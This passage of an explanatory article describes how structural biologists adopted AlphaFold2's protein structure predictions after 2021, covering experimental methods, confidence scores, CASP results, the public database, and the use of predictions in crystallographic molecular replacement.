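# How structural biology absorbed AlphaFold's protein structure predictions after 2021

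## Measured and predicted protein structures, and how each is checked

AlphaFold2 is an artificial-intelligence system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Its developer, the London company DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), released the code in July 2021, along with a free public database of 365,000 predicted shapes. A year later the database held more than 200 million, according to Hill and Stein's *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026). Before AlphaFold2, structural biologists relied chiefly on experiments, working on one protein at a time. Decades of this work had produced structures for around 100,000 different proteins, compared with billions of known sequences, according to the AlphaFold2 paper, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021).

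A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. Almost all organisms use the same twenty. Each link in the chain is called a residue, and a typical protein has several hundred. Forces among the residues make the chain collapse into a particular shape, called its fold. Longer proteins often fold into two or more compact units, called domains, joined by stretches of chain called linkers. DNA encodes the sequence of residues directly, so biologists can read it cheaply from a genome, but the genome does not show the fold as directly.

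The fold matters because a protein works by touching other molecules, and its shape determines which ones it can touch and where. The AIDS virus needs an enzyme called HIV-1 protease to replicate. Laboratories published the enzyme's structure in 1989, showing a well-defined pocket where it cuts proteins. Chemists then designed molecules to fill that pocket, and in 1995 US regulators approved one of them, saquinavir, as the first drug of its kind. Hill and Stein use the case as their example of structure-based drug design, though they add that an emergency review process made it unusually quick.

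### From gene to deposited structure

To measure a structure, a laboratory first clones the gene by copying it into a piece of DNA that a host cell, often a bacterium, can use. The host expresses, or makes, the protein, and the team purifies it by separating it from the rest of the cell. The team then takes measurements, uses them to build a model of where the atoms lie, and refines the model by shifting the atoms in small steps so that it better fits the data and known chemistry. Projects fail at every stage, and a single success can take months or years (Mohnen and Gans, 2026, *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*).

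The last step is to deposit the structure in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive founded in 1971. Journals have required this since the 1990s. Hill and Stein put the median wait between collecting the data and depositing the structure at 11 months, with another 5 months before the structure becomes public. The structure from an experiment that began with an AlphaFold prediction in the summer of 2021 would therefore typically have become public towards the end of 2022.

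Three methods supply nearly all of these measurements. In X-ray crystallography, researchers crystallize the protein, so that vast numbers of copies line up in the same orientation, and pass an X-ray beam through the crystal. The crystal scatters the beam into a pattern of spots, from which crystallographers compute a map of the protein's electrons. A good map shows every atom, including those of a drug bound in the protein's pocket. The method's main weakness is its need for a crystal, which many proteins, especially flexible ones, do not form. A flexible segment in an otherwise rigid protein also blurs so much that it disappears from the map.

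Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) needs no crystal. Researchers freeze a thin film of protein solution so fast that the water sets like glass, then image many thousands of individual molecules with an electron microscope. Each image is a flat projection of one molecule at an unknown angle, and software combines the images into a three-dimensional density map. The method suits large complexes and proteins embedded in cell membranes. But the microscopes cost millions of dollars, and the maps are often blurred in places, where researchers must infer the positions of individual atoms.

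Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy works on proteins in solution. Radio pulses in a strong magnetic field make atomic nuclei resonate, and the resonances show which atoms lie near each other. These measurements give a list of constraints, and the deposited entry is usually a set of slightly different models that all satisfy them. NMR handles flexible proteins better than the other two methods, but in large proteins the signals overlap too much to separate.

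Crystallography's share of structures fell from 84% in 2019 to 66% in 2023, according to PDBe (2024), the archive's European partner. Over the same period, electron microscopy's share rose from 13% to 32% and NMR's fell from about 3% to 2%. Electron microscopy had already reached 17% in 2020, before the public release of AlphaFold2, so its growth after 2021 is not in itself evidence of AlphaFold's influence.

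With all three methods, the data are seldom enough to build an atomic model from scratch, so the modeller also uses the known sequence and the standard lengths and angles of chemical bonds. *Methods for Determining Structure*, a guide by the archive's US partner, RCSB PDB, therefore advises readers to be a bit critical of any entry, since each one mixes observation with prior knowledge. An experimental structure is also a model, but unlike a predicted structure, it was fitted to measurements of that very protein.

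### The missing phases

Crystallography has a further difficulty, and it is the one on which AlphaFold had its earliest practical effect. Every spot in the diffraction pattern corresponds to a wave. The electron density at any point in the crystal is the sum of all those waves, each with its own strength (amplitude) and its own offset (phase):

density at (x, y, z) = (1/V) × Σ |F| cos[2π(hx + ky + lz) − φ]

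Here V is the volume of the crystal's repeating unit, the whole numbers h, k and l label a spot, |F| is the amplitude of its wave and φ is its phase. A detector records how bright each spot is, which gives |F| but not φ. Nobody can do the sum without φ, because the phases determine how the waves combine. Two equally strong waves produce a tall peak where their crests coincide and cancel out where a crest meets a trough.

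Crystallographers call this the phase problem. One common solution is experimental phasing, in which the team adds heavy atoms such as metals, or atoms such as selenium that scatter X-rays distinctively, and works out the phases from the small changes these cause. The other is molecular replacement, which takes approximate phases from the known structure of a similar protein. The risk with molecular replacement is that a map computed partly from a model tends to resemble that model even if the model is wrong.

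### Resolution, R-free and r.m.s.d.

Structural biologists usually cite three numbers when they discuss a structure's quality. One is resolution, which describes how much detail the data contain. It is measured in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre, and smaller values mean finer detail. At about 1 Å, every atom stands out in the map. At 3 Å or worse, the map shows only the general course of the chain, and the modeller has to infer the rest.

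R-free measures how well a crystallographic model fits the diffraction data. Crystallographers first calculate the diffraction pattern that the finished model should produce. The R-value is the sum of the differences between the calculated and observed amplitudes, divided by the sum of the observed amplitudes, so 0 is a perfect match. A random arrangement of atoms gives about 0.63, according to RCSB PDB's *Crystallographic Structure Factors and Electron Density, Resolution, and R-value*. Refinement adjusts the model to lower the R-value, and given enough freedom it will fit noise as readily as signal. Crystallographers therefore set aside about 10% of the diffraction spots before refinement and never fit the model to them. R-free is the R-value calculated from those spots alone. It is usually somewhat higher than the ordinary R-value, and a wide gap between the two suggests that the model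 has been fitted to noise. The most common R-free values across the PDB archive are between 0.22 and 0.25, according to RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics*.

The root-mean-square deviation (r.m.s.d.) compares two structures, whereas resolution and R-free concern one structure and its data. To calculate it, one superimposes the two structures as closely as possible, measures the distance between each pair of matching atoms, and takes the square root of the average squared distance. The calculation usually includes only one atom per residue, the alpha carbon of the backbone. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) gives a typical r.m.s.d. of 0.6 Å between two crystal structures of the same protein in different crystal arrangements. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.

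Because r.m.s.d. squares each distance, it is very sensitive to a few large errors. Suppose 90 of a predicted protein's 100 residues sit 0.5 Å from their true positions, while a loop of 10 sits 10 Å away. The squared distances add up to 90 × 0.25 + 10 × 100 = 1,022.5. Dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives 3.2 Å, which looks mediocre even though nine tenths of the model is close to perfect. For this reason, Jumper and colleagues reported a variant that leaves out the worst-fitting 5% of residues.

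### What AlphaFold2 takes in and gives out

AlphaFold2's main input is a protein's amino acid sequence. Before the neural network runs, search programs find the sequences of the protein's evolutionary relatives in large databases and align them, so that each column holds the corresponding residue from every relative. Columns that vary together can indicate which residues touch in the folded protein. If residues 30 and 95 touch, a mutation that makes one bulkier may survive only where the other has become smaller, and this pattern shows up across many species. The program can also use experimental structures of a few relatives as templates, but it does nearly as well without them. It depends much more on the alignment, and its accuracy drops substantially when there are fewer than about 30 sequences.

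The network passes information back and forth between this alignment and a table of all pairs of residues, then assigns every residue a position in space. It repeats the process several more times, each time using the previous result as input. This takes about a minute on one graphics processor for a protein of 384 residues, not counting the database search.

DeepMind trained the network on PDB structures released up to April 2018 and about 350,000 predictions from an earlier version. Predicting a protein's structure requires no new measurement of that protein, but it relies on half a century of measurements of other proteins. If the protein was already in the PDB by 2018, the training data may also have included its measured structure. The training also affects which shape the network predicts. Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, suggest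 thinking of it as the shape a protein takes under conditions where it is likely to crystallise, which need not be its shape in a living cell.

AlphaFold outputs coordinates for every atom except the hydrogens, plus two kinds of error estimate. Readers have to rely on these estimates for much of the checking that diffraction data and R-free allow for a crystal structure, because a prediction comes with no measurements. Anyone who doubts a PDB entry can read its validation report, and often download the measurements and recompute the map.

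The first estimate is pLDDT, short for predicted local distance difference test. The test compares a model with an experimental structure and measures, for each residue, how many of the distances to nearby residues the model reproduces within set tolerances. AlphaFold2 predicts that score, from 0 to 100, without the experimental structure. Above 90, the highest band, both the backbone and the side chains are usually right, according to *pLDDT*, a training page from EMBL-EBI, the European institute that hosts the database. Between 70 and 90, the backbone is usually right but some side chains point the wrong way. Scores from 50 to 70 count as low, and those under 50 as very low. It took the field several years of testing to settle how reliable these predicted scores are.

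A segment may score very low because it has no fixed shape in nature, or because the program lacked the information to find its shape. Floppy segments are normally missing from a crystal structure, but AlphaFold2 gives coordinates for every residue, so only the score marks such a segment as unreliable. DeepMind (2021) told users not to interpret regions below 50 except as a hint of disorder. A high score can also mislead. The human protein 4E-BP2 has no fixed shape on its own and forms a helix only when it binds a partner. AlphaFold2, whose training set included the bound form, predicts the helix with high confidence.

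The second estimate, predicted aligned error (PAE), is needed because pLDDT measures only local confidence. EMBL-EBI's *PAE* defines it as the expected error, in ångströms, in the position of residue X when the predicted and true structures are superimposed on residue Y.

A predicted protein of 300 residues might have two domains, residues 1 to 150 and 151 to 300, joined by a hinge, with a pLDDT above 90 at every residue. The prediction might place the domains side by side, with a groove between them that looks like a good place for a drug to bind. Residue 40's near neighbours all belong to the first domain, so its pLDDT depends on distances within that domain. If the second domain were rotated 90 degrees about the hinge, hardly any of those local distances would change, for residue 40 or for any other residue away from the hinge. The pLDDT scores would therefore be equally high for either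 arrangement.

The PAE might be 2 Å between residues 40 and 120, which are both in the first domain, but 25 Å between residues 40 and 220, which are in different domains. This means that the program has found each domain's shape but not where one lies relative to the other. On the square plot that accompanies every database entry, this protein would show two dark blocks along the diagonal and two pale ones off it. The groove between the domains is an accident of how the program drew them. The same problem occurs in a real protein, MDC1, which helps cells respond to DNA damage. Its two domains look close together in the AlphaFold Database, but the PAE shows that their relative placement is essentially random.

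### CASP, the blind contest

A program's estimates of its own errors need an outside check. For structure prediction, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP) has provided one every two years since 1994. Experimenters who have solved a structure, or are about to, share the protein's sequence but withhold the coordinates. Prediction groups typically have three weeks to submit models, which independent assessors then compare with the experimental result. Competitors can't tune their methods to the answers because they haven't seen them. The first round had 33 targets and 35 groups. In the fourteenth, in 2020, which AlphaFold2 entered, about 100 groups submitted tens of thousands of models. The seventeenth collected its models in the summer of 2026. The organisers choose difficult targets. Some have a relative in the PDB that can serve as a template, and others resemble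 no known structure.

CASP's main score, the GDT_TS (global distance test, total score), avoids the weakness of r.m.s.d. by counting residues instead of averaging distances. As McCoy, Sammito and Read (2022) set it out in *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement*, it is the average of four percentages, the shares of alpha carbons that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their true positions:

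GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

The 100-residue protein with the misplaced loop scores 90 because 90% of its residues are inside all four limits, even though its r.m.s.d. is 3.2 Å.

CASP treats a model with a GDT_TS above 90 as competitive with experiment. Bouatta and colleagues use a stricter rule of thumb, in which 70 means that the overall course of the chain is right, 90 means that the atomic details are right, and only a score above 95 puts a prediction within the accuracy of an experiment. The loop example gives some reason to prefer their rule, since a user who cared about those ten residues would find the model useless. GDT_TS also ignores side chains, which often determine whether a drug will bind. Assessors commonly cut large proteins into domains and score each one separately, so a high GDT_TS can leave open how the domains fit together, which PAE addresses.

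Crystal structures contain errors and artefacts of their own, so CASP's organisers regard a perfect score of 100 as highly unlikely. Over the three rounds to 2024, the share of single-protein targets that the best models matched to within 1 Å did not grow. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues consider this consistent with predictions converging on the experimental limit. If they are right, improving a prediction at that limit could no longer raise its score, because the remaining disagreement with the experiment would lie within the uncertainty of the measurement.

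## From a blind test to 200 million public predictions, 2020 to 2022

For most of CASP's history, structure prediction improved slowly. Up to 2016, the winning group's average GDT_TS rarely exceeded 40, according to Hill and Stein. DeepMind first entered in 2018 with the original AlphaFold and averaged nearly 60. In November 2020, AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90, about the score at which CASP's organisers consider a model competitive with an experiment.

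The early scores may come from harder proteins than the late ones. Hill and Stein treat the series as averages over all targets, but the chart of past winners in *AlphaFold* (2020), DeepMind's announcement of the result, covers only "free-modelling" targets. These have no recognisable relative in the PDB. Groups had always done better when a relative could serve as a template, so the score of 40 is probably for free-modelling targets only. The jump is large either way, since AlphaFold2's median was 92.4 over all targets and 87.0 on the free-modelling ones.

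AlphaFold2 was also far ahead of the other entrants. CASP ranks groups by how many standard deviations they score above the average. McCoy and colleagues put AlphaFold2's score at two to three times the runner-up's, even though the other groups had also improved considerably that year. Bouatta and colleagues note that a recently solved structure picked at random from the PDB would usually be easier to predict than a CASP target.

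For a few targets, AlphaFold2's blind prediction may have been better than the laboratory structure that CASP scored it against. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* later compared both with the original NMR measurements for three targets. The prediction fitted the measurements at least as well as the laboratory structure for two of them. The laboratory structure fitted better for the third, a protein that moves a great deal in solution.

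The averages also hide a weakness, because the assessors scored many domains separately. *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology*, a July 2023 editorial by Read, Baker and colleagues in three crystallography journals, says that many AlphaFold models, including some from the 2020 round, place domains badly relative to each other.

### Whether the problem was solved

DeepMind announced the result as "a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology". MIT Technology Review repeated the claim in its headline, *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020). John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said the problem was solved "in some sense". Venki Ramakrishnan, a structural biologist and Nobel laureate, called the result a stunning advance that had come decades before many people in the field would have predicted. Hill and Stein report that some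 people at the meeting described an atmosphere of shock and denial.

Andrei Lupas was one of the assessors, and his institute had already used an AlphaFold2 model to determine a structure it had failed to solve for close to a decade. The following spring, *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) called the result an "astonishing breakthrough".

Part of the disagreement over "solved" arises because the "protein folding problem" covers two questions. The first is what shape a given sequence folds into. In 1972 the chemist Christian Anfinsen argued that the sequence should in principle determine the shape, and CASP tests whether anyone can predict it. The second is how the chain reaches that shape. In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a typical protein could take about 10^300 shapes, too many to try one by one in the age of the universe, yet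 some proteins fold within milliseconds. The chain must therefore follow some kind of route. AlphaFold2 predicts the final shape but not how the chain reaches it.

Read and colleagues attribute the program's most serious limits to how it works. It has learned patterns from known structures and sequences, they write, and programs of this kind "know almost nothing about physics and chemistry". It predicts the single shape that best matches those patterns, but a real protein may switch between several shapes, depending on acidity, temperature or whatever is bound to it. A mutation that destabilises the protein may still match the patterns, so the program can predict a normal-looking structure.

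Mirdita, Schütze and colleagues (2022), in *ColabFold*, raise the narrower objection that predicting structure from the sequence alone is still unsolved, because AlphaFold2 also needs an alignment of related sequences. In practice, this matters more than AlphaFold2's inability to predict the folding pathway. A biologist can identify the residues lining a protein's pocket without knowing the pathway, but not without enough related sequences.

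In 2020, DeepMind itself listed unsolved problems, including complexes of several proteins, binding to DNA, RNA and small molecules, and the exact positions of side chains. Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold*, the company's five-year retrospective, wrote that AlphaFold2 had solved the protein *structure prediction* problem. This is more precise than the original claim because it doesn't suggest that AlphaFold2 explained folding, though it is still generous given Mirdita and colleagues' point. Some scientists took the original claim further than DeepMind had. By 2023, Read and colleagues were hearing anecdotal reports of grant and paper reviewers who believed that AlphaFold had made experimental structural biology redundant.

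### The database, release by release

For more than seven months after the announcement, biologists outside DeepMind had no general access to AlphaFold2. The company worked with a few specialist groups while it considered how to open up the system. Meanwhile, academic researchers reproduced many of AlphaFold2's ideas in their own program, RoseTTAFold, which was less accurate. DeepMind released the AlphaFold2 code in July 2021, and the AlphaFold Database opened on 22 July, according to EMBL-EBI.

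The first release covered 21 organisms. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* (Varadi, Anyango and colleagues, 2021) lists 23,391 predictions for humans, 4,363 for the bacterium *E. coli* and 55,799 for soybean. The later additions, described in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* (Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues, 2023), drew on UniProt, the standard public collection of protein sequences.

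| Date | What DeepMind and EMBL-EBI added |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | About 365,000 structures, including almost all human proteins |
| December 2021 | About 560,000 more, covering most of Swiss-Prot, the part of UniProt that curators check by hand |
| January 2022 | Proteins of organisms on the World Health Organization's priority lists |
| July 2022 | Most of the remaining sequences in UniProt, for a total above 200 million |
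| November 2022 | Corrected structures for about 4% of the database |

The November correction fixed a numerical bug in the July release. The bug had spoiled more than eight million predictions, but the affected structures had low pLDDT scores, so a user who checked the scores would have had some warning. DeepMind had also used less computation on each of the July structures, running the network only once per sequence. For Swiss-Prot and the selected organisms, it had run five versions of the network and kept the most confident result.

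The 200 million predictions also contain far fewer than 200 million different shapes, because many proteins evolved as modified copies of others. Varadi and colleagues describe how researchers sorted the 214 million sequences into 52 million groups by similarity, then compared the predicted shapes and reduced the number of groups to 18.8 million. After they removed fragments, 2.3 million groups with at least two members remained.

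The July 2022 release did not cover every known protein, though Hill and Stein describe it that way. It left out chains shorter than 16 residues. The maximum length was 2,700 residues for sequences in Swiss-Prot or from the selected organisms, and 1,280 for all others. For human proteins over the limit, DeepMind supplied overlapping pieces of 1,400 residues. The release also omitted all viral proteins, sequences with non-standard amino acids, and most isoforms, the alternative versions of a protein that cells can make from one gene.

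Varadi and colleagues give no reasons for these limits, saying only that they were under discussion. The cap on length is probably there because longer chains need more memory on the graphics processor. Mirdita and colleagues describe the demand as heavy even at about 1,000 residues. The absence of viruses is harder to explain. DeepMind had predicted the structures of several Covid-19 virus proteins in 2020, and laboratories later confirmed two of the predictions, for ORF3a and ORF8. Viral proteins are often harder to predict because they have few known relatives, but that was true of those two as well. Without viral proteins in the database, virologists had to make their own predictions or find someone else's during the pandemic.

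Outside groups later filled much of this gap. According to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database welcomes community datasets*, a laboratory at Seoul National University contributed more than 350,000 viral predictions, and the University of Glasgow contributed more than 85,000. By September 2026 the home page of EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* gave a total of over 260 million predictions.

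The database also went out of date because UniProt's curators kept revising the sequences it was built from. *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* (Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues, 2025) found that 631 of the 20,504 full-length human entries, about 3%, conflicted with UniProt's June 2025 release. EMBL-EBI and Google DeepMind resynchronized the database with UniProt that autumn and added isoforms.

### Why biologists could use it at once

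With the AlphaFold database, a biologist could look up a finished structure in seconds and read the confidence scores beside it. Specialists could have managed with the code alone, but running AlphaFold2 in its original form required more than two terabytes of storage for the sequence databases and a graphics processor with plenty of memory. The search for related sequences could take hours for one protein. The database's licence allows both academic and commercial use, but DeepMind did not offer the same terms for AlphaFold 3 in 2024.

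Many biologists could see the predictions without visiting the new site. From the first release, UniProt displayed them on its pages, as did Pfam and InterPro, which group proteins into families. Someone who looked up a protein in UniProt to check its sequence or function would find a predicted structure there too. This probably increased adoption as much as free access did, because it reached people who would never have looked for a structure.

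Researchers used ColabFold to predict structures missing from the database, such as those of mutants, viral proteins, proteins from newly sequenced microbes and artificial proteins, and to predict how two proteins fit together. ColabFold, by Mirdita and colleagues, is free software that runs predictions from a browser. The user pastes in a sequence, and the developers' server finds related sequences and returns an alignment. The network then runs on a graphics processor that Google lends to anyone with an account, and the page shows the structure with its pLDDT and PAE.

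Most of ColabFold's speed comes from its search, which is 40 to 60 times faster than AlphaFold2's. ColabFold uses a faster search program and first compares the user's sequence with 29.3 million representative sequences instead of all 277.5 million in the collection. It searches the rest of a group only when that group's representative matches. It then filters the alignment to keep the sequences varied, since near-copies add little information about which residues touch.

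The shortcut barely reduced accuracy. On the 2020 CASP targets, ColabFold had an average TM-score of 0.887, compared with 0.888 for AlphaFold2 and 0.754 for RoseTTAFold. The TM-score measures overall similarity to the experimental structure, and a perfect match scores 1. Mirdita and colleagues had tuned their search on some of those targets, which slightly favours ColabFold, but the gap to AlphaFold2 is too small for this to matter much. On a server with one graphics processor, ColabFold could predict close to 1,000 structures a day.

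Users also got AlphaFold2 to predict how proteins fit together, although DeepMind had built the first release for single chains. Mirdita and colleagues found that this often worked if they joined two proteins with an artificial linker and submitted them as one chain. Minkyung Baek got a similar effect without a linker by leaving a gap in the residue numbering. ColabFold offered the numbering method and later added AlphaFold-Multimer, DeepMind's own version for complexes.

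*Foldy*, a 2024 paper on a rival web tool, credits ColabFold and a similar notebook from DeepMind with doing the most to make AlphaFold available. It also notes that their sessions time out, their free processors are limited, and large batches are awkward to run. These drawbacks hardly matter for small jobs. *Cracking AlphaFold2*, a guide for teachers of undergraduate biochemistry, recommends ColabFold to those without a computing cluster and reports typical waits of 30 minutes to an hour.

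### How quickly structural biologists took it up

The best evidence on adoption within structural biology comes from *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026). It matched 245,396 PDB entries to 87,656 papers and checked which papers cited AlphaFold2. Papers that cited it accounted for 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024. The share was 38.7% for cryo-EM and 20.2% for X-ray crystallography.

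Weighting the cryo-EM and X-ray rates by each method's share of structures in 2023 gives a combined figure of about 26%, which does not quite match the reported overall rate. Sun and colleagues presumably calculated the overall rate on a different base, but they do not explain the difference. The gap between the two methods is too large for this discrepancy to account for. For the field as a whole, "between a fifth and a quarter" is a safer estimate than the exact decimal.

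For both methods the share rose quickly, then more slowly, and then levelled off. Sun and colleagues fitted this S-shape with a logistic curve, the standard description of how a new technology spreads:

share at time t = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

K is the level at which adoption settles, r sets how steeply it climbs, and m is when it reaches half of K. Early on, the curve is almost indistinguishable from unlimited exponential growth, so the data provide very little information about K until growth starts to slow. Sun and colleagues found that data up to late 2022, some 18 months after the release, were enough to predict the later plateau, which suggests that the slowdown had begun by then. They conclude that AlphaFold2 spread unusually fast but followed the same pattern as many earlier tools.

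A forecaster working in late 2022 could not have done this, however. The curve is plotted by deposition date, and the paper that cites AlphaFold2 often appears months after the deposit, so much of the evidence for the 2022 part of the curve would have arrived in 2023.

Use of AlphaFold2 may have kept rising after citations levelled off, because citation counts can overstate or understate use. A paper may cite AlphaFold2 in its introduction, or compare a finished structure with the prediction, without having used the prediction in the work. Other teams use a prediction and cite nothing, or cite only the software through which they got it. These missing citations are likely to become more common as the tool becomes routine. By July 2023, Read and colleagues were already calling predictions standard practice as starting models in crystallography, and few authors keep citing standard practice.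 But it is also plausible that use itself levelled off well below 100%, since a crystallographer who already has an experimental structure of the same protein has little need of a prediction.

DeepMind's own figures also suggest that citations undercount use, though less clearly than they first appear to. Hassabis and colleagues report more than 35,000 papers that cite AlphaFold and more than 200,000 that "incorporated elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methodology". But *Five years on, Google DeepMind’s AlphaFold shows why science may be AI’s killer app* (Kahn, 2025) describes the larger group as papers to which AlphaFold contributed "directly or indirectly", which could include work that only builds on other people's use of it.

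The database's operators report a much wider group of users. In October 2025 EMBL reported over three million users in more than 190 countries, and Hassabis and colleagues put over a million of them in low- and middle-income countries. A month later, *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) reported 4,501,953 website users and more than 18,000 downloads of whole-organism collections. The operators' user totals differ by over a million, perhaps because they count different things. A website's total can count someone twice if they use two computers, and it can include a student who looked once. It would miss a biologist who sees the predictions only inside UniProt.

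## Crystallographers adopt predictions as starting models, from 2021

Crystallographers could use AlphaFold's predictions immediately because molecular replacement already derived phases from an approximate structure. Michael Rossmann and David Blow laid the method's foundations in 1962, but according to *Facing the phase problem* (2023), demand for it came only after laboratories had solved enough structures to use as starting models.

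By 2020, about 80% of new crystal structures relied on molecular replacement, up from about half in 2000, according to McCoy and colleagues' survey of the PDB. Another 15% or so came from crystals so similar to earlier ones that crystallographers could reuse the phases almost directly. Only about 5% relied on experimental phasing. AlphaFold could therefore change the source of the phases in only a small share of projects, but that share included many of the proteins least similar to any already solved.

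### Orienting and placing the model

The crystallographer first chooses a model, traditionally the structure of a related protein, and trims off parts that are likely to differ. A program then finds the molecule's orientation in the crystal, described by three angles, and its position, described by up to three distances. Checking every combination would take an astronomical amount of time even on modern computers (Dodson, 2021, *Introduction to molecular replacement*), so programs search for the orientation first and then the position.

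They can do this because the brightness of the spots, without any phases, is enough to calculate a Patterson map, which shows the distances and directions between pairs of atoms. Pairs within one molecule turn with the molecule but stay the same wherever it sits, so the program finds the orientation by rotating the model's map until it matches the crystal's. It then uses pairs that span neighbouring molecules, which do depend on position, to place the rotated model. Phaser, the program behind most of the results below, keeps these two stages but scores candidates by probability instead of simple overlap.

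The program discards placements in which neighbouring copies of the model collide. It ranks the rest by log-likelihood gain (LLG), which measures how much better the placed model accounts for the measured spots than the same atoms scattered at random. A second score, the translation-function Z-score (TFZ), measures how many standard deviations a position's score is above the average for the positions tried. An LLG above about 60 and a TFZ above 8 usually mean the placement is correct. McCoy and colleagues accept a lower LLG for some crystal symmetries, and as low as 30 for crystals without symmetry.

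Once the model is in place, the program calculates phases from it and combines them with the measured amplitudes to produce a first electron-density map. The map is biased towards the model, but because the amplitudes come from the crystal, it can still show atoms that the model lacks or has in the wrong place. The crystallographer corrects the model, recalculates the phases and repeats. A poor model may start with an R-value of about 0.55 even when its placement is correct. Dodson writes that the placement is probably wrong if refinement can't bring the value below 0.50.

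### Why a solved relative was necessary

Whether the search succeeds depends mainly on the quality of the data and on two properties of the model. One is its accuracy, the r.m.s.d. (r) between its atoms and their true positions. The other is its completeness, the fraction (f) of the crystal's scattering that it accounts for. In simplified form, the relationship that McCoy and colleagues describe is:

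expected LLG from one spot ∝ f² × exp[−(8π²/3) × (r/d)²]

Here d is the fineness of the detail the spot records, in ångströms, and the program adds up every spot's contribution. A model that is half as complete has a quarter of the LLG. Doubling the error from 1 Å to 2 Å cuts the contribution of a 6 Å spot to about a ninth, and that of a 3 Å spot to less than a thousandth. A model may therefore fail if it is accurate but too small, or complete but with a domain out of place.

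High-resolution data can make up for a weak starting model. At 1 Å resolution, a single atom can be enough to start from, and at 2.2 Å, the median for the PDB, a short piece of helix may be enough. By about 3 Å, a typical crystal needs a model of the whole structure with an r.m.s.d. below 1 Å.

Crystallographers can't measure a model's r.m.s.d. before solving the structure, so they used sequence similarity as a guide. The usual rule was that the model should share at least 25% to 30% of its residues with the target. Dodson's example of a calcium-binding protein shows that this guide was only rough. The protein changes shape when it binds calcium, and the crystal held the calcium-free form. The PDB contained two structures of a relative that shared 38% of its sequence, one with calcium and one without. The calcium-free structure worked easily as a model, while the other failed, although the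 two had identical sequences.

If no relative was close enough, the team usually turned to experimental phasing, and had to hope that the protein still gave good crystals with selenium or heavy metals added. Some groups tried computed models instead, and one helped to solve the structure of the bacterial protein RodA in 2018. But early attempts to improve a distant relative's structure by computer generally moved it further from the target, McCoy and colleagues write. AlphaFold2's models of the crystallized proteins in the 2020 CASP round had an average r.m.s.d. of 1.27 Å over the parts that matched, and covered most of each protein.

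### Preparing a prediction for the search

Even an accurate prediction usually needs some editing before the search. *Putting AlphaFold models to work with phenix.process_predicted_model and ISOLDE* (Oeffner, Croll and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that automates this by deleting residues with a pLDDT below 70. These residues often trail away from the body of the protein in shapes they do not have in the crystal, and if left in, they would collide with neighbouring molecules.

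The tool next converts the pLDDT of each remaining residue into a B-factor. Every structure file has a column for this number, which describes how widely an atom's position is smeared out, and Phaser gives less weight to atoms with high B-factors. AlphaFold writes pLDDT in the same column. Without conversion, Phaser would therefore give the least weight to the residues that AlphaFold had predicted most confidently. The conversion has two steps:

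estimated error = 1.5 × exp[4 × (0.7 − pLDDT/100)]

B = (8π²/3) × (estimated error)²

A pLDDT of 90 corresponds to an error of about 0.7 Å and a B-factor of 12. At the cut-off of 70, the error is 1.5 Å and the B-factor about 60.

Finally, the tool can split the chain into domains so that Phaser can place each one separately. It can link every pair of residues with a mutual PAE below 5 Å and find densely linked groups, or it can separate compact regions by shape alone. Neither method always works, so crystallographers often try both. Splitting a correct prediction can make a crystal harder to solve, because the LLG depends on the square of the model's completeness. A quarter of a model placed alone gives only a sixteenth of the LLG.

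PDB entry 8ewh illustrates the whole procedure. It is one of several hundred crystal structures solved again from predictions by Keegan, Simpkin and Rigden (2024) in *The success rate of processed predicted models in molecular replacement*. The data have a resolution of 2.33 Å, and the crystal's smallest independent unit contains two copies of the protein. AlphaFold2's prediction differed from the true structure by an r.m.s.d. of 2.5 Å because its domains were at the wrong angles to one another, and a search with the full prediction failed.

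Keegan and colleagues removed the residues with a pLDDT below 70 and used Slice'N'Dice to cut the rest into four pieces. Each piece matched its part of the crystal structure much better than the whole prediction had. Phaser then placed all eight pieces, four for each copy of the protein, with an LLG of 3,458. Refinement brought R-free to 0.33, and automatic rebuilding lowered it to 0.30, which is typical of a largely correct structure that still lacks water and other small molecules.

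Three cases from Oeffner and colleagues failed for similar reasons:

| Crystal | Search with the unprepared or unsplit prediction | Search after preparation |
|---|---|---|
| DDX21, a human enzyme that unwinds RNA | No solution | Two domains placed, LLG 567 |
| BamA, a bacterial membrane protein | Wrong placement, LLG 25 | Three domains placed, LLG 1,013 |
| Human exonuclease 5 | Correct placement, LLG 582, but rejected because loose ends collided | Loose ends deleted, LLG 676 |

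In the exonuclease case, Phaser found the correct solution but discarded it. An inexperienced user could have concluded that the prediction was wrong, even though its core was good enough to solve the structure.

The prediction also helps with model building after the search. Crystallographers used to trace missing loops into the map over many rounds of building. Oeffner and colleagues instead took the full prediction for an 810-residue fly protein, UNC-45, pulled its misplaced domain into position and let the rest settle into the map. They had to correct some side chains that were predicted with confidence but did not fit the density. The work took about half a working day and gave an R-free of 0.215, compared with 0.226 for the original structure. This was an easier test than a new protein would be, because the original structure had been in the PDB since 2011 and AlphaFold2 could have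 been trained on it.

### A project revived after six years

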